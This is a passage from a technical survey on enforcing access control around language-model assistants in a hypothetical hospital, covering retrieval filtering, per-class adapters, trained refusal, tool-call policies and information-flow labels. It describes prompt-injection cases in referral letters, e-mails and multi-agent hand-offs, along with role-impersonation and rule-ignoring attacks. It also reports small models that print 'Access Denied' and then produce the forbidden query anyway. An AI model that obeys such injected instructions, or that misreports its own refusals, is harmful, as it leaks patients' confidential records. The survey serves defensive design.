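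*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks both the requester's role and their assignment to the patient. It was built for an invented clinic with 24 people and 105 documents, which makes 2,520 possible requests. The gate permitted 259 of them. In another 367 cases, the requester had a permitted role but no assignment to the patient. A rule based on roles alone would have released those too, more than doubling the total. The gate's decisions don't depend on the wording of a request, so rephrasing it cannot widen what the gate releases.

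The hospital can apply R before or after the search. It can filter before the search by storing permissions with each chunk and having the database skip chunks the caller may not read, or by building a separate index for each role. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, point out that separate indexes make searches fast but store every shared chunk once for each role that can read it.

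Filtering after the search is easier to build. The database returns the k nearest chunks from the whole store, and a program drops the forbidden ones before the model sees them. Suppose a clerk may read 5% of the chunks and the assistant asks for ten. If the permitted chunks are spread evenly, an average of half a chunk survives, and the clerk often gets no answer although the right document exists. The search can compensate by examining more candidates. Han and colleagues estimate how many more from the inflation factor

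λ = ⌈ chunks in the index / chunks in it that the caller may read ⌉,

which is 20 for this clerk. For a caller who can read most of the store, λ is small and filtering afterwards can be the cheaper choice. Missing documents are a safety problem as well as a nuisance, since a clinician who does not see a relevant note may choose the wrong treatment.

Late filtering is also less secure because the database has already returned the forbidden text, so a single bug in the filter would pass it to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this method "insufficient alone" and uses it as a second check behind permissions stored with the chunks, with a separate index for the most restricted class. That combination would suit the hospital, which could keep psychiatric notes in the separate index.

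### Asking the model to withhold

A third option is to put all the documents in the prompt and tell the model what the caller may not learn. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) tested how well models follow such rules when they answer questions about a database. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini refused 71% of the requests it should have refused, and 86% when a separate model call checked the drafted query against the policy. Longer and more complicated policies made every system less reliable.

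Those models are old, but newer ones also make serious mistakes. Thornton and colleagues gave seven model configurations 214 situations from court cases under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the court-based label in 87.8% of them, but only 20 of the situations were prohibited disclosures, and the model permitted 11 of those. In *ARBITER* (2025), a fixed role filter had better precision and recall than the model-based filters.

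Checking the answer for copied text does not solve the problem either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, added a guard that eliminated word-for-word copying of 20 tokens or more. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one open model. The model had the documents in its prompt and could paraphrase them. Telling the model to withhold information may help with tone or relevance, but the hospital should not count it as access control.

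A model is also a poor choice for writing the permissions. Thornton and colleagues asked models to label each of the clinic's documents once, and then let the gate enforce the labels. The models matched the reference label for sensitivity on 78 to 86% of documents, but matched the reference list of permitted roles on only 23 to 80%, depending on the model. One person had written the reference labels, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable disagreements, but the models were also inconsistent. When the same model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. A document's text can show that it concerns depression, but usually not which nurses the hospital has decided to trust with it. The hospital should copy permissions from the system that the document came from, or have a responsible employee set them.

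### Permissions that are out of date or too generous

A correct filter can still enforce outdated permissions, because the index holds only copies of them. If a nurse moves to another ward on Monday and the index doesn't refresh its permissions until Sunday, she can search her old patients' notes for six days. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against storing the result of a permission check to save time, because the system must then update every stored result when the permission changes. In a retrieval index, one policy change can require rewriting the metadata of every chunk it affects.

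The hospital can avoid much of this rewriting by storing only slow-changing facts with each chunk, such as the patient's number and the permitted roles. The gate then looks up the nurse's current assignments in the staff system for each search. To measure the remaining delay, the hospital can plant a document containing a unique phrase, revoke a test account's access to it, and search for the phrase from that account every few minutes until the document stops appearing.

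Over-shared files can be exposed even when the permissions are up to date and the filter applies them correctly. For example, a manager may have shared a spreadsheet of staff sick leave with "everyone" because that was the quickest way to send it to two colleagues. It may have gone unnoticed in an obscure folder for years, but an assistant that searches by meaning may return it to any employee who asks why a ward is short of staff. Before indexing a folder, the hospital should list the files that all staff can open, check them for personal data, and leave out the doubtful ones until their owners confirm the sharing. The hospital can also test access by signing in as a new employee with no patients and searching for words such as "diagnosis", "salary" and "complaint".

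Copies of content can remain after access to the original is revoked. When a clinician loses access to a note, the assistant's summary of it may still be in the conversation history, in a cache of answers to common questions, or in an agent's memory. Denning and Denning observed that when an owner revokes a privilege, the system must also revoke the privileges that users had derived from it. Derived text needs similar treatment. If each summary and cached answer is stored with the identifiers of its source documents, the gate can check the caller's rights to all of them before showing the text again, although this doesn't protect information the clinician has already read.

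Deleting a vector from the index may not erase it. Many vector databases only mark the vector as removed, and Liu and colleagues cite work showing that an intruder with access to the index can turn such vectors back into text until the operator rebuilds the index. The danger to the hospital is unclear. In that work's test on clinical notes, the standard tool recovered almost nothing, even without a defence, because it handled medical language poorly. A tool trained on medical text might do better, so it would be prudent to rebuild the index after deleting sensitive notes.

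### The confused deputy

The checks above assume that the document store can identify the user making each request. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes what can happen otherwise. At the timesharing company Tymshare, a compiler had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

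Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the permission of whoever ran it, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Giving the compiler a list of forbidden names was not a sensible fix, because programmers would have to extend the list whenever someone added a sensitive file.

The hospital would recreate the problem if it gave its assistant a service account that can read every note. If a billing clerk asked the assistant why a patient's stay was so long, the store would check only the assistant's permissions and could release a psychiatric note that the clerk isn't allowed to open. This could happen even if the clerk meant no harm and nobody had injected a prompt or stolen a key. The design is still tempting because one account is simple to set up and no search fails for lack of permission.

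Brauchler advises designers to treat a language model as a potential attacker and deny it anything they would not give to one. Thornton and colleagues similarly give the assistant exactly the requester's permissions and no credentials of its own. The hospital can do this by passing the delegated token with each search, so that the store checks the clerk's rights. The indexing program must read every document, but it can be a separate program that answers no questions. If the log shows the service account as the reader of every note, the assistant probably has too much authority. The hospital can test this directly by signing in as a clerk and asking the assistant for a note that the clerk cannot open.

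Hardy preferred a more thorough remedy, the capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would have held one capability for its statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. The user could not have supplied one for the billing file. For the letter-drafting agent, the equivalent is a reference to one patient's notes that works only while the agent is writing the letter.

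### Tool permissions for a single task

An assistant with the same rights as its user can still misuse them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that checking a user's identity before retrieval does not stop malicious instructions in a document the user is allowed to read. For example, a clinician might have permission to read thousands of notes and send email to anyone. If a hidden instruction in a referral letter takes over her agent while it is drafting a discharge letter, the agent can use all of those permissions, although the task requires only a small part of them.

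Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, reduce the agent's authority to what its current task needs. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. For a discharge letter, the rules might be:

- allow *read notes* when the patient is number 4471;
- allow *look up doctor* when the patient is number 4471;
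- allow *send e-mail* when the recipient is in the hospital's directory of family doctors.

The software applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It then returns an explanation so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

Writing rules for every possible task would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before it has seen any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

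A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if it allows nothing that was not already allowed. A solver, a program that decides such questions by logic, makes this comparison, and any proposal that fails it needs approval. When the agent finds the family doctor's address, for instance, the policy can narrow automatically from the whole directory to that address. If an injected instruction persuades the model to propose an outside address, the solver classifies the change as an expansion.

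Shi and colleagues tested the system on two collections of simulated tasks with prompt injections. On AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking and travel, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These figures come from a deliberately permissive setting that approved every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial rules and all expansions on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would not be asked often.

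Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules reduced the failure rate on ASB to zero. This is encouraging for the hospital, because its agents perform a few routine tasks and the IT department could write the rules for each task once. The department could also add permanent rules that no task policy can override, such as a ban on sending attachments outside the hospital.

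*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes in writing such rules, and that a malicious tool result may cause an update to loosen them. The solver prevents a loosening from going unnoticed, but a busy clinician may still approve it. Progent also does not cover attacks that only change the text of an answer or that use only permitted calls. For example, the rules for the discharge letter let the agent read patient 4471's notes and e-mail the patient's family doctor. An instruction in the referral letter could make it copy a confidential psychiatric assessment into that e-mail, and every tool call would pass the check.

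## Controlling access to what a model has learned

The hospital also fine-tuned its assistant on clinical notes, and the document store's permissions do not apply to what the assistant learned from them. The assistant can use that information in an answer without opening any file. Suppose a billing clerk asks why Anna Keller's stay in March lasted three weeks. The store withholds the psychiatric notes, so the search returns only invoices. But if the fine-tuning data included notes about Keller, the assistant may still write that she was recovering from an overdose. The access log will show only a search of billing documents.

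Fine-tuning works through the notes in small batches. After each batch, it shifts the trained weights w slightly, so as to make the text of those notes more probable:

w ← w − η∇L(w).

Here L measures how badly the model predicts the batch, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η is the step size. The next batch changes the same weights again. After thousands of steps, no weight corresponds to Keller's record alone, so the hospital cannot set a permission on that record inside the model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting leakage to unauthorised users a critical risk of fine-tuning on internal data. The clerk can cause this leakage without any special skill. The assistant may also invent a diagnosis, and the clerk cannot tell whether it is real.

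The available remedies differ mainly in what they guarantee.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep restricted notes out of training and supply them by retrieval | The weights contain nothing from the notes | The store's permissions work, and the notes do not enter training by another route |
| Train a separate adapter for each permission class | No weights trained on a forbidden class contribute to the answer | Staff sort the notes correctly, and the system picks the right adapters |
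| Combine the outputs of two models | A limit on the probability of any word that only one model favours | Each secret occurs in only one of the two training sets |
| Train or steer the model to refuse | None, only a measured failure rate | Real attacks resemble the tested ones |

### Keeping restricted notes out of training

The most reliable remedy is to train only on text that every caller may read, and to let the assistant fetch the rest from the document store. The store's permissions then control who sees Keller's notes, and the weights contain nothing about her that could leak. The hospital can still teach the assistant its style of discharge letter by fine-tuning on letters about invented patients. It also has to keep the notes from entering the weights indirectly, as they would if an engineer later fine-tuned the assistant on conversation logs that quote them.

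Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *AdapterSwap* that retrieval depends on finding the right documents, and that long retrieved passages slow the model down. They instead trained adapters that each covered more than 50 million tokens on average. Training on notes is therefore most tempting for questions that draw on thousands of notes at once, such as which complaints tend to precede a readmission.

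### A separate adapter for each permission class

LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two narrow matrices, and training changes only B and A. If the hospital trains one adapter on psychiatric notes and another on billing documents, whatever the model learns from the psychiatric notes is stored in one file, which the hospital can put in its access matrix like any other object.

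In AdapterSwap, a selector ranks the adapters by how well they fit the question, and the system excludes those the caller may not use. Fleshman and colleagues give the example of an invented hospital where a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patients' payments, while the finance officer gets one based on payroll and supplies.

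They tested the system on pages from 21 websites, with one adapter per site. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured how well it predicted the second half, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model has to choose between. Mistral 7B had a perplexity of 1.9 when the right adapter was available and 28.2 when it was not.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines access control as correct if every answer uses only weights trained on data classes that the caller may access, plus weights that no restricted class has affected. A system that sends each request to the right adapters meets this definition whatever the caller types. The system fails if someone files a psychiatric note among the billing documents, if the original model had already learned from the notes, or if callers can alter their own list of classes.

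If each combination of permissions has its own adapter, n independent permissions require up to 2ⁿ adapters. For 10 permissions, that is up to 1,024, including one for callers with no permissions. Training them also repeats work, because each class of data belongs to half of the combinations. A single psychiatric note would be used to train up to 512 adapters. Most organisations would need far fewer adapters, because only some combinations correspond to real jobs.

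Merging avoids the repeated training. The hospital trains 10 adapters, one for each class, and computes the others by averaging:

ΔW = (1/|D|) Σ ΔWᵢ, summed over the classes i in D.

Adapter i changes the model by ΔWᵢ = BᵢAᵢ. If D is the set of classes that a caller may use, the combined change is the average of ΔWᵢ over the |D| classes in D. A standard matrix factorisation compresses this average to the size of a single adapter. The result contains only permitted classes, so the caller remains isolated from the others.

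Combining adapters loses much of their usefulness. Jayaraman and colleagues measured the difference in a model's accuracy on a class's questions between using the right adapters and the wrong ones. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions about ten subjects, with callers who had access to two subjects. The difference was 0.59 for an adapter trained on both subjects together, but only 0.18 for a merged adapter. Running both adapters at once and averaging their activations gave 0.20, but this method deteriorated faster than merging as they added subjects.

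More complex ways of averaging adapters may not help. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, averaged the directions of the adapters' changes separately from their sizes and found no consistent advantage over plain averaging. They suspect that the adapters interfere with each other in the network's nonlinear layers, which this kind of averaging doesn't account for. Lazier and colleagues (2025), in *AC-LoRA*, instead merge the adapters' responses, weighted by a similarity score, and report results at least as good as those of leading methods for mixing adapters.

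The bigger problem for the hospital is that adapters are too coarse. Its clinicians are allowed to read only their own patients' notes, but a psychiatric adapter would combine notes from all the department's patients. One adapter per patient would be impractical, since Jayaraman and colleagues report problems with more than a handful of classes. Adapters would suit knowledge that a whole department is allowed to share, such as its treatment routines.

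An auditor can check the separation by asking the same questions as two users who have no class in common and comparing the accuracy of the answers. In their tests, Jayaraman and colleagues treated an accuracy gap above 0.2 as enough to conclude that the control worked. A gap near zero is harder to interpret. When they divided medical questions into artificial classes by clustering, the gap almost vanished because all the adapters had learned from similar data. The control still worked, and their best membership inference test identified the active adapter almost perfectly.

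### Combining two models

Segal and colleagues (2025), in *DOMBA*, train two models on different documents, each with a mixture of access levels, and combine the probabilities that the two give to each possible next token. They use an average that stays close to the smaller value, such as the harmonic mean:

h(p, q) = 2pq / (p + q) ≤ 2 · min(p, q).

Suppose only the first of two models was trained on Keller's notes. It gives "overdose" a probability of 0.9 after "Keller was admitted following an", while the second model gives it 0.001. The ordinary average would be about 0.45, but the harmonic mean is 0.002. The harmonic mean stays high for words that both models give a high probability, so it preserves general medical knowledge.

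The limit is weaker than it looks from the formula because the combined values have to be scaled up to add to 1, and the scaling is larger when the models disagree about many words. The formula also gives no protection if both models have learned the secret, which could happen if Keller's notes went into one training set and a letter about her into the other. The combined model takes no account of who is asking, so it withholds the detail even from Keller's own psychiatrist, who would have to get it through retrieval.

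### Training a model to refuse

Another approach leaves the restricted knowledge in the model and teaches the model to withhold it from callers who lack permission. Klisura and colleagues also tried this in their database tests. They gave each database four roles, ranging from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables. An ordinary program determined which of about 55,000 requests each system should refuse.

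The experiments compared one model deciding alone with a two-step design in which a second call checks the query, using GPT-4o-mini, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama and Mistral were also fine-tuned to refuse without a checker. On a scale where 1 means no missed or mistaken refusals, the fine-tuned Mistral scored 0.93 on databases like those in its training data, but 0.66 on a second collection with longer policies. The two-step design with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.85 on that second collection without fine-tuning.

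The paper reports these false permits, the share of forbidden requests that a system allowed, on the second collection:

| Design | Short policies | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini decides alone | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checking step | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for the checking step on long policies. It reports 33% false permits, but also that the system refused 97.4% of the requests it should have refused, which would leave only 2.6% false permits. The GPT-4o-mini figures are consistent if the table actually counts over-refusals (legitimate requests that the system refused), or if the 97.4% refers to permits. So with long policies, the two-step design either let through a third of the forbidden requests or blocked a third of the legitimate ones. Smaller models sometimes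 wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway.

Newer methods do much better. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues) adds a subtle signal of the user's identity to each query and trains the model to release sensitive information only when the signal belongs to an authorised user. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the caller's permissions in the system prompt and trains the model to write, before it answers, which permission the question requires, then which permissions the caller has, and then whether they match. The training examples include callers with the right permission, a wrong one and none.

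Two other methods change the model's activations while it runs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that permissions shift the activations mostly along a few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. Their method changes an activation h only within such a small set of directions:

h′ = h + αRᵀ(z′ − z), where z = Rh.

R extracts the part of h that lies along those directions, z′ is the corrected version for the caller's permission level, and α sets the strength. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compute a typical activation for each permission. They push each request's activation towards the one for the caller's permission and away from the others, and refuse requests that lie too far off.

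| Method | Restricted material | Attacks tested | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Hazardous knowledge in the weights | Fixed jailbreaks, persuasion written by GPT-4o, automatically refined prompts | At most 0.27% succeeded for callers with the wrong permission, and up to 9.1% for callers with none |
| Sun and colleagues | Medical records in the prompt | Orders to ignore the rules, or to act as an administrator | 1.0% of answers leaked, against 14.0% with rules in the prompt alone |
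| Zhang and colleagues | Answers meant for other departments | Impersonating another role, disguised instructions | 8.4 to 10.1% succeeded, against 28 to 31% with rules in the prompt alone |

The 9.1% comes from the smallest of Li and colleagues' three models, and the other two also stayed below 0.3% for callers without permission. SudoLM, an earlier trained method they ran for comparison, did far worse. With the smallest model, it answered every restricted question from callers with the wrong permission, even without an attack. Li and colleagues' method somewhat reduces accuracy for authorised callers, and one model lost ten percentage points on a general knowledge test. Sun and colleagues' result is less relevant to the clerk's question, because their test placed the record in the prompt, and the hospital could prevent that leak by not retrieving the record.

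### Whether refusal counts as access control

There is a reasonable case for counting trained refusal as access control. It can handle many more permissions than separate adapters can. A single model handled all 1,234 permission labels in one of Li and colleagues' datasets. Steering can also give partial answers, so that a clerk sees a patient's admission date without the diagnosis. Conventional access controls also expose data when someone configures them badly, and a failure rate of 0.1% may be lower than the rate of such mistakes in a busy hospital.

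The comparison with a faulty gate fails when someone attacks repeatedly. Correcting a wrong rule in a gate closes the leak for every wording of the request, whereas a successful jailbreak reveals only one of an unknown number of wordings that work. If each attempt has a 9% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can also learn from the failures. Low measured rates are also less reassuring than they look. Li and colleagues' test set had 732 questions, so 0.14% is a single success, and even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%.

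Jayaraman and colleagues argue that access control is absolute, meaning that a system either enforces a permission or does not. They reject differential privacy as a substitute because its protection is probabilistic. *No More, No Less* similarly distinguishes between shrinking the computation that a caller can reach and training the model to deny access to it. A model trained to refuse still holds Keller's diagnosis, and anyone who copies the weights can remove the refusal by further training. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantees and recommend their method as an addition to existing access control. Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2025) add that guardrails are not legally sufficient where the law requires guaranteed security, such as in healthcare.

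The case against relying on refusal is stronger. The hospital should assume that any caller of the assistant can obtain anything in its weights, and should train each model or adapter only on notes that all of its callers are allowed to read. Refusal is still worth adding as a second layer because it will stop most careless questions and some deliberate ones.

### Revoking what a model has learned

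If a clinician moves to another department, the hospital can revoke her access to an adapter by changing one entry in the list of permissions, and the change can take effect at her next request. Removing what the model learned from a patient's record is harder. Deleting the adapter trained on that record, along with its backups and any merged adapters computed from it, removes everything the model learned from that class of data, so the department also loses what the adapter learned from other records.

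Retraining the adapter without the record keeps that knowledge. Fleshman and colleagues removed documents from their training sets and retrained only the affected adapters, which contained less than 0.1% as many weights as the original model. This was up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole collection. Mistral's perplexity on the removed documents rose from 1.4 to 15.4. This advantage largely disappears if the hospital has trained an adapter for every combination of permissions, because it might have to retrain 512 of them for one patient.

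After retraining, the hospital can be certain that the new weights contain nothing from the removed notes, because the notes were not used to train them. This requires a list of the notes used to train each adapter, including copies and letters that quote them. Retraining also has to start from weights that predate the notes. If an engineer saves time by continuing from the old adapter, the new one may retain information from the notes.

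Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the trained weights until the model no longer reproduces the record. Fleshman and colleagues note that methods for editing a model's knowledge cannot guarantee the complete removal of a training example. The hospital can test whether the assistant still completes Keller's notes from their first halves, and whether it predicts the notes any better than a model trained without them. Passing both tests would be good evidence of removal, but another question might still reveal the diagnosis. The second test also requires a model trained without the notes, and if the hospital has one, it can use that model instead of unlearning.

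The classifier is much easier to correct. It has only 21 parameters, so after each withdrawal the hospital can refit it in seconds without the patient's row.

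## Controlling where information may flow

Access control determines whether a clinician may open Anna Keller's note. She can then paste it into an e-mail or a spreadsheet, and the note's permissions do not apply to the copy. This mattered less when secrets were on paper. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, observes that a pen cannot leak a document without its user's help, whereas the author of a program can make it copy whatever it displays. Every summary the hospital's assistant writes copies information from the documents it has read.

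Flow control attaches the restriction to the information itself. Each piece of data carries a label, and the system compares it with the destination's label before letting the data go there.

### Labels and how they combine

Labels need an order. The notation a ⊑ b means that information with label a may flow to a place with label b. In the simplest scheme, public ⊑ secret, so public data may enter a secret file but secret data may not enter a public one. Military labels combine a level with a set of compartments, which are subject areas such as nuclear weapons:

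(i, x) ⊑ (j, y) if i ≤ j and x ⊆ y.

A secret nuclear report may flow into a top-secret nuclear file. It may not flow into a top-secret file that lacks the nuclear compartment, because the readers of that file might not be cleared for nuclear matters.

Labels that list the permitted readers suit a hospital better. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels in FIDES, Microsoft's design for securing agents. Information may then flow only to places where every reader is on its list.

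When a program combines data with labels a and b, the result takes their join, a ⊔ b, which is the lowest label at least as restrictive as both. The join of public and secret is secret. For lists of readers, the join is the intersection:

{clinician, nurse, psychiatrist} ⊔ {clinician, nurse, billing clerk} = {clinician, nurse}.

Researchers call a set of labels with such an order and such joins a lattice. Although the join is a cautious rule, it can still give combined information too low a label. In Landwehr's example, a picture of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon" may each be unclassified, but together they might be top secret. Similarly, in the hospital, a list of the patients on ward 7 and a sign showing that ward 7 treats addiction would together reveal who is being treated for addiction. No formula finds such combinations, so a person has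 to label them.

Denning and Denning describe two rules that enforce the order for a running program with a fixed clearance. The program can read only data at or below its clearance (no read up) and write only to places at or above it (no write down). A military program with a secret clearance can read confidential files but not write to them, even if it has read nothing secret. A fixed clearance therefore labels far too much data as secret. A high-water mark reduces the problem by starting the program's label at the lowest level and raising it to the join of the labels on everything the program has read. The mark never falls, however, so once the program reads one secret file, all its later output is labeled secret.

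Information can also move without anyone copying it. Suppose x is a secret that is either 0 or 1, and a program runs this line:

if x = 0 then y := 0 else y := 1

Afterwards y equals x, although no instruction copied x into y. Denning and Denning call this an implicit flow. A system can catch it by giving the program's current position a label. Inside the "if", that label includes the label of x, and the system applies it to everything the program writes there. It is harder to catch a program that prints "done" if x is 0 and otherwise loops forever, because the lack of output reveals that x is not 0. A program can also reveal x by how long it runs, which labels on data do not track.

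A language model has no such lines to trace, so its answer has to take the join of everything in the prompt.

### A note, an e-mail and a message

Labels can also describe how far the hospital trusts the source of some data. The order is trusted ⊑ untrusted, and anything that mixes the two is untrusted. While secrecy labels keep secret data out of public places, these integrity labels keep untrusted data from influencing decisions that only trusted people should make.

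Suppose a clinician asks the assistant to tell Keller's physiotherapist, who works outside the hospital, when Keller is going home. The assistant reads Keller's note and a recent e-mail from the physiotherapist, then writes its message. The label on the assistant's context, meaning everything in the prompt so far, changes as follows.

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
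|---|---|---|
| The clinician makes the request | Public, trusted | Public, trusted |
| The assistant reads the note | Secret, trusted | Secret, trusted |
| The assistant reads the e-mail | Public, untrusted | Secret, untrusted |
| The assistant writes "Friday at ten" | Secret, untrusted | Secret, untrusted |

Costa and colleagues propose two policies for calls to tools. The first permits an action with consequences only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. The second permits a message only if every recipient may read the data in it. The message to the physiotherapist fails both. A message that said only "Thank you for your e-mail" would also fail both, because the system cannot determine that the note had no influence on those words. If the assistant saves its draft, the file gets the same label, and an assistant that opens the file the next day is then labelled secret and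 untrusted too.

Label creep occurs when all the data ends up at the top of the lattice after a few steps. The control then blocks nearly everything, so staff are tempted to switch it off. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in networks of agents that shared a task of up to 20 tool calls. They counted the calls that brought in secret data or came from an agent that had already been exposed to it. Spreading the work over more agents lowered the count, because each agent has its own memory. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped, as did linking agents directly, since an intermediary picks up the label of everything it passes on. However, more links also mean more traffic to monitor. Labels rose even with the ideal links for each task, and they concluded that such systems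 need a way to lower labels. The simulation involved no language model, so its percentages may not carry over to real agents.

### Prompt injection as a breach of integrity

Suppose an attacker has taken over the physiotherapist's mail account and adds a hidden instruction to forward Keller's notes to another address. The prompt now contains both the clinician's request and the attacker's instruction, and the model may follow either. If it follows the attacker's, untrusted text has determined an action that only the clinician should decide. In terms of labels, information has flowed from a source labeled untrusted to a place that requires trusted input.

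A system can therefore block the action without recognising the attack. The forwarding call comes from a context labelled "untrusted", so the tool's policy blocks it whether the e-mail contained a crude command, a subtle hint or nothing suspicious. Secrecy labels alone would keep the notes from the attacker's address, but the attacker could still make the assistant cancel Keller's appointments, because doing so reveals no information.

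The labels have to stay outside the model, because a model that follows an attacker's instruction may also give the wrong source for that instruction. Several research groups have therefore built the enforcement into the ordinary program around the model.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Most of these designs build on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023. One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. In CaMeL, a 2025 design, the first model writes its plan as a computer program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works, and FIDES is similar in most respects. Suppose the clinician's request is now "If the physiotherapist's e-mail asks when Keller is going home, send her the date."

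1. The planning model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, finds out whether it asks for the date and, if so, takes the date from the note and sends it.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the e-mail in a variable with the label "untrusted" and the note in another with the label "secret". The planning model never sees the contents of either.
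3. The program passes the e-mail to the quarantined model with the question whether it asks for a discharge date. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, and the answer inherits the e-mail's label.
4. If the answer is yes, the program passes the note alone to the quarantined model and gets back a date, which inherits the note's label.
5. Before the program calls the e-mail tool, the interpreter checks the labels of the recipient and the text. The recipient's address comes from the hospital's directory and the date from the note, so both are trusted. The physiotherapist is not among the note's readers, but the policy can allow this release because the clinician asked for it.

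An attacker who controls the e-mail can change the answer in step 3 from no to yes. He then receives the date, which the clinician was prepared to send to that account anyway. He cannot add a recipient or a second message, because untrusted data can only affect which of the program's existing branches runs.

The yes-or-no limit matters because a longer answer could carry a new instruction back to the planner. In FIDES, the type of an answer is part of its label, with the order yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse an untrusted sentence. The number of questions also matters, because each yes-or-no answer carries one bit. A program that asked 20 questions could pass on 20 bits, enough to identify one of about a million values.

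CaMeL fixes the whole program in advance, whereas FIDES plans one step at a time. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing it would raise the context's label. The planner can open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label and some later calls will fail. This approach allows more kinds of task but causes some label creep.

FIDES does not stop implicit flows. If the clinician asks the agent to book a psychiatric follow-up when the note mentions an overdose and a routine one otherwise, an outside booking service can tell from the booking whether the note mentions an overdose. Costa and colleagues accept this because banning all implicit flows would block almost every externally visible action after the agent reads something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a guarantee that also covers such leaks, stated in terms of probabilities because a language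 model's answers are partly random.

### Isolated apps, shells and teams of agents

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates programs instead of labelling data. It gives each app its own model and memory, and connects the apps only through a trusted hub. An app that needs something from another sends the hub a request in a fixed format, and the user has to permit it. A malicious referral letter could mislead the hospital's letter-writing app, but the letter would never reach the e-mail app. The user still has to judge whether each request is reasonable.

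Agents increasingly work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands, because this lets them search files and run scripts. A label checker cannot predict from a command's text which files it will open. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, therefore observe each command as it runs and compute

label of the command = context ⊔ every file it opens ⊔ every server it contacts.

The Flowsh system keeps a command's changes to files in a temporary layer and applies them only after a check. It checks network requests before they leave because nobody can recall them once they are sent. It also stores each file's label with the file, so a secret draft stays labeled secret in the next session. The tracking is coarse, since a command takes on the label of any file it opens, even if it doesn't use that file.

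Labels are easily lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The first two agents handled a hidden instruction in the applicant database as data, so it did no harm there. But the second agent put the summary into its request to the third, whose planner treated the entire request as coming from its user. The third agent e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and labelled data through separate channels. The hospital needs the same separation if its letter-drafting agent hands text to a mailing agent.

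### Lowering a label on purpose

Without exceptions to the flow rules, a hospital could not send discharge letters. One such exception is declassification, the deliberate, authorised lowering of a secrecy label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) pairs it with endorsement, which lets someone treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose.

The program declassified Keller's discharge date by sending it to the physiotherapist. The untrusted e-mail could influence whether the program sent the date, but the clinician's request had fixed what it could send and to whom. Robust declassification is a stricter rule that permits a release only if untrusted data had no influence on the decision. The release would have met this rule if the clinician had asked the program to send the date regardless of what the e-mail said. The hospital could accept the looser rule for discharge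 dates and require the stricter one for psychiatric notes.

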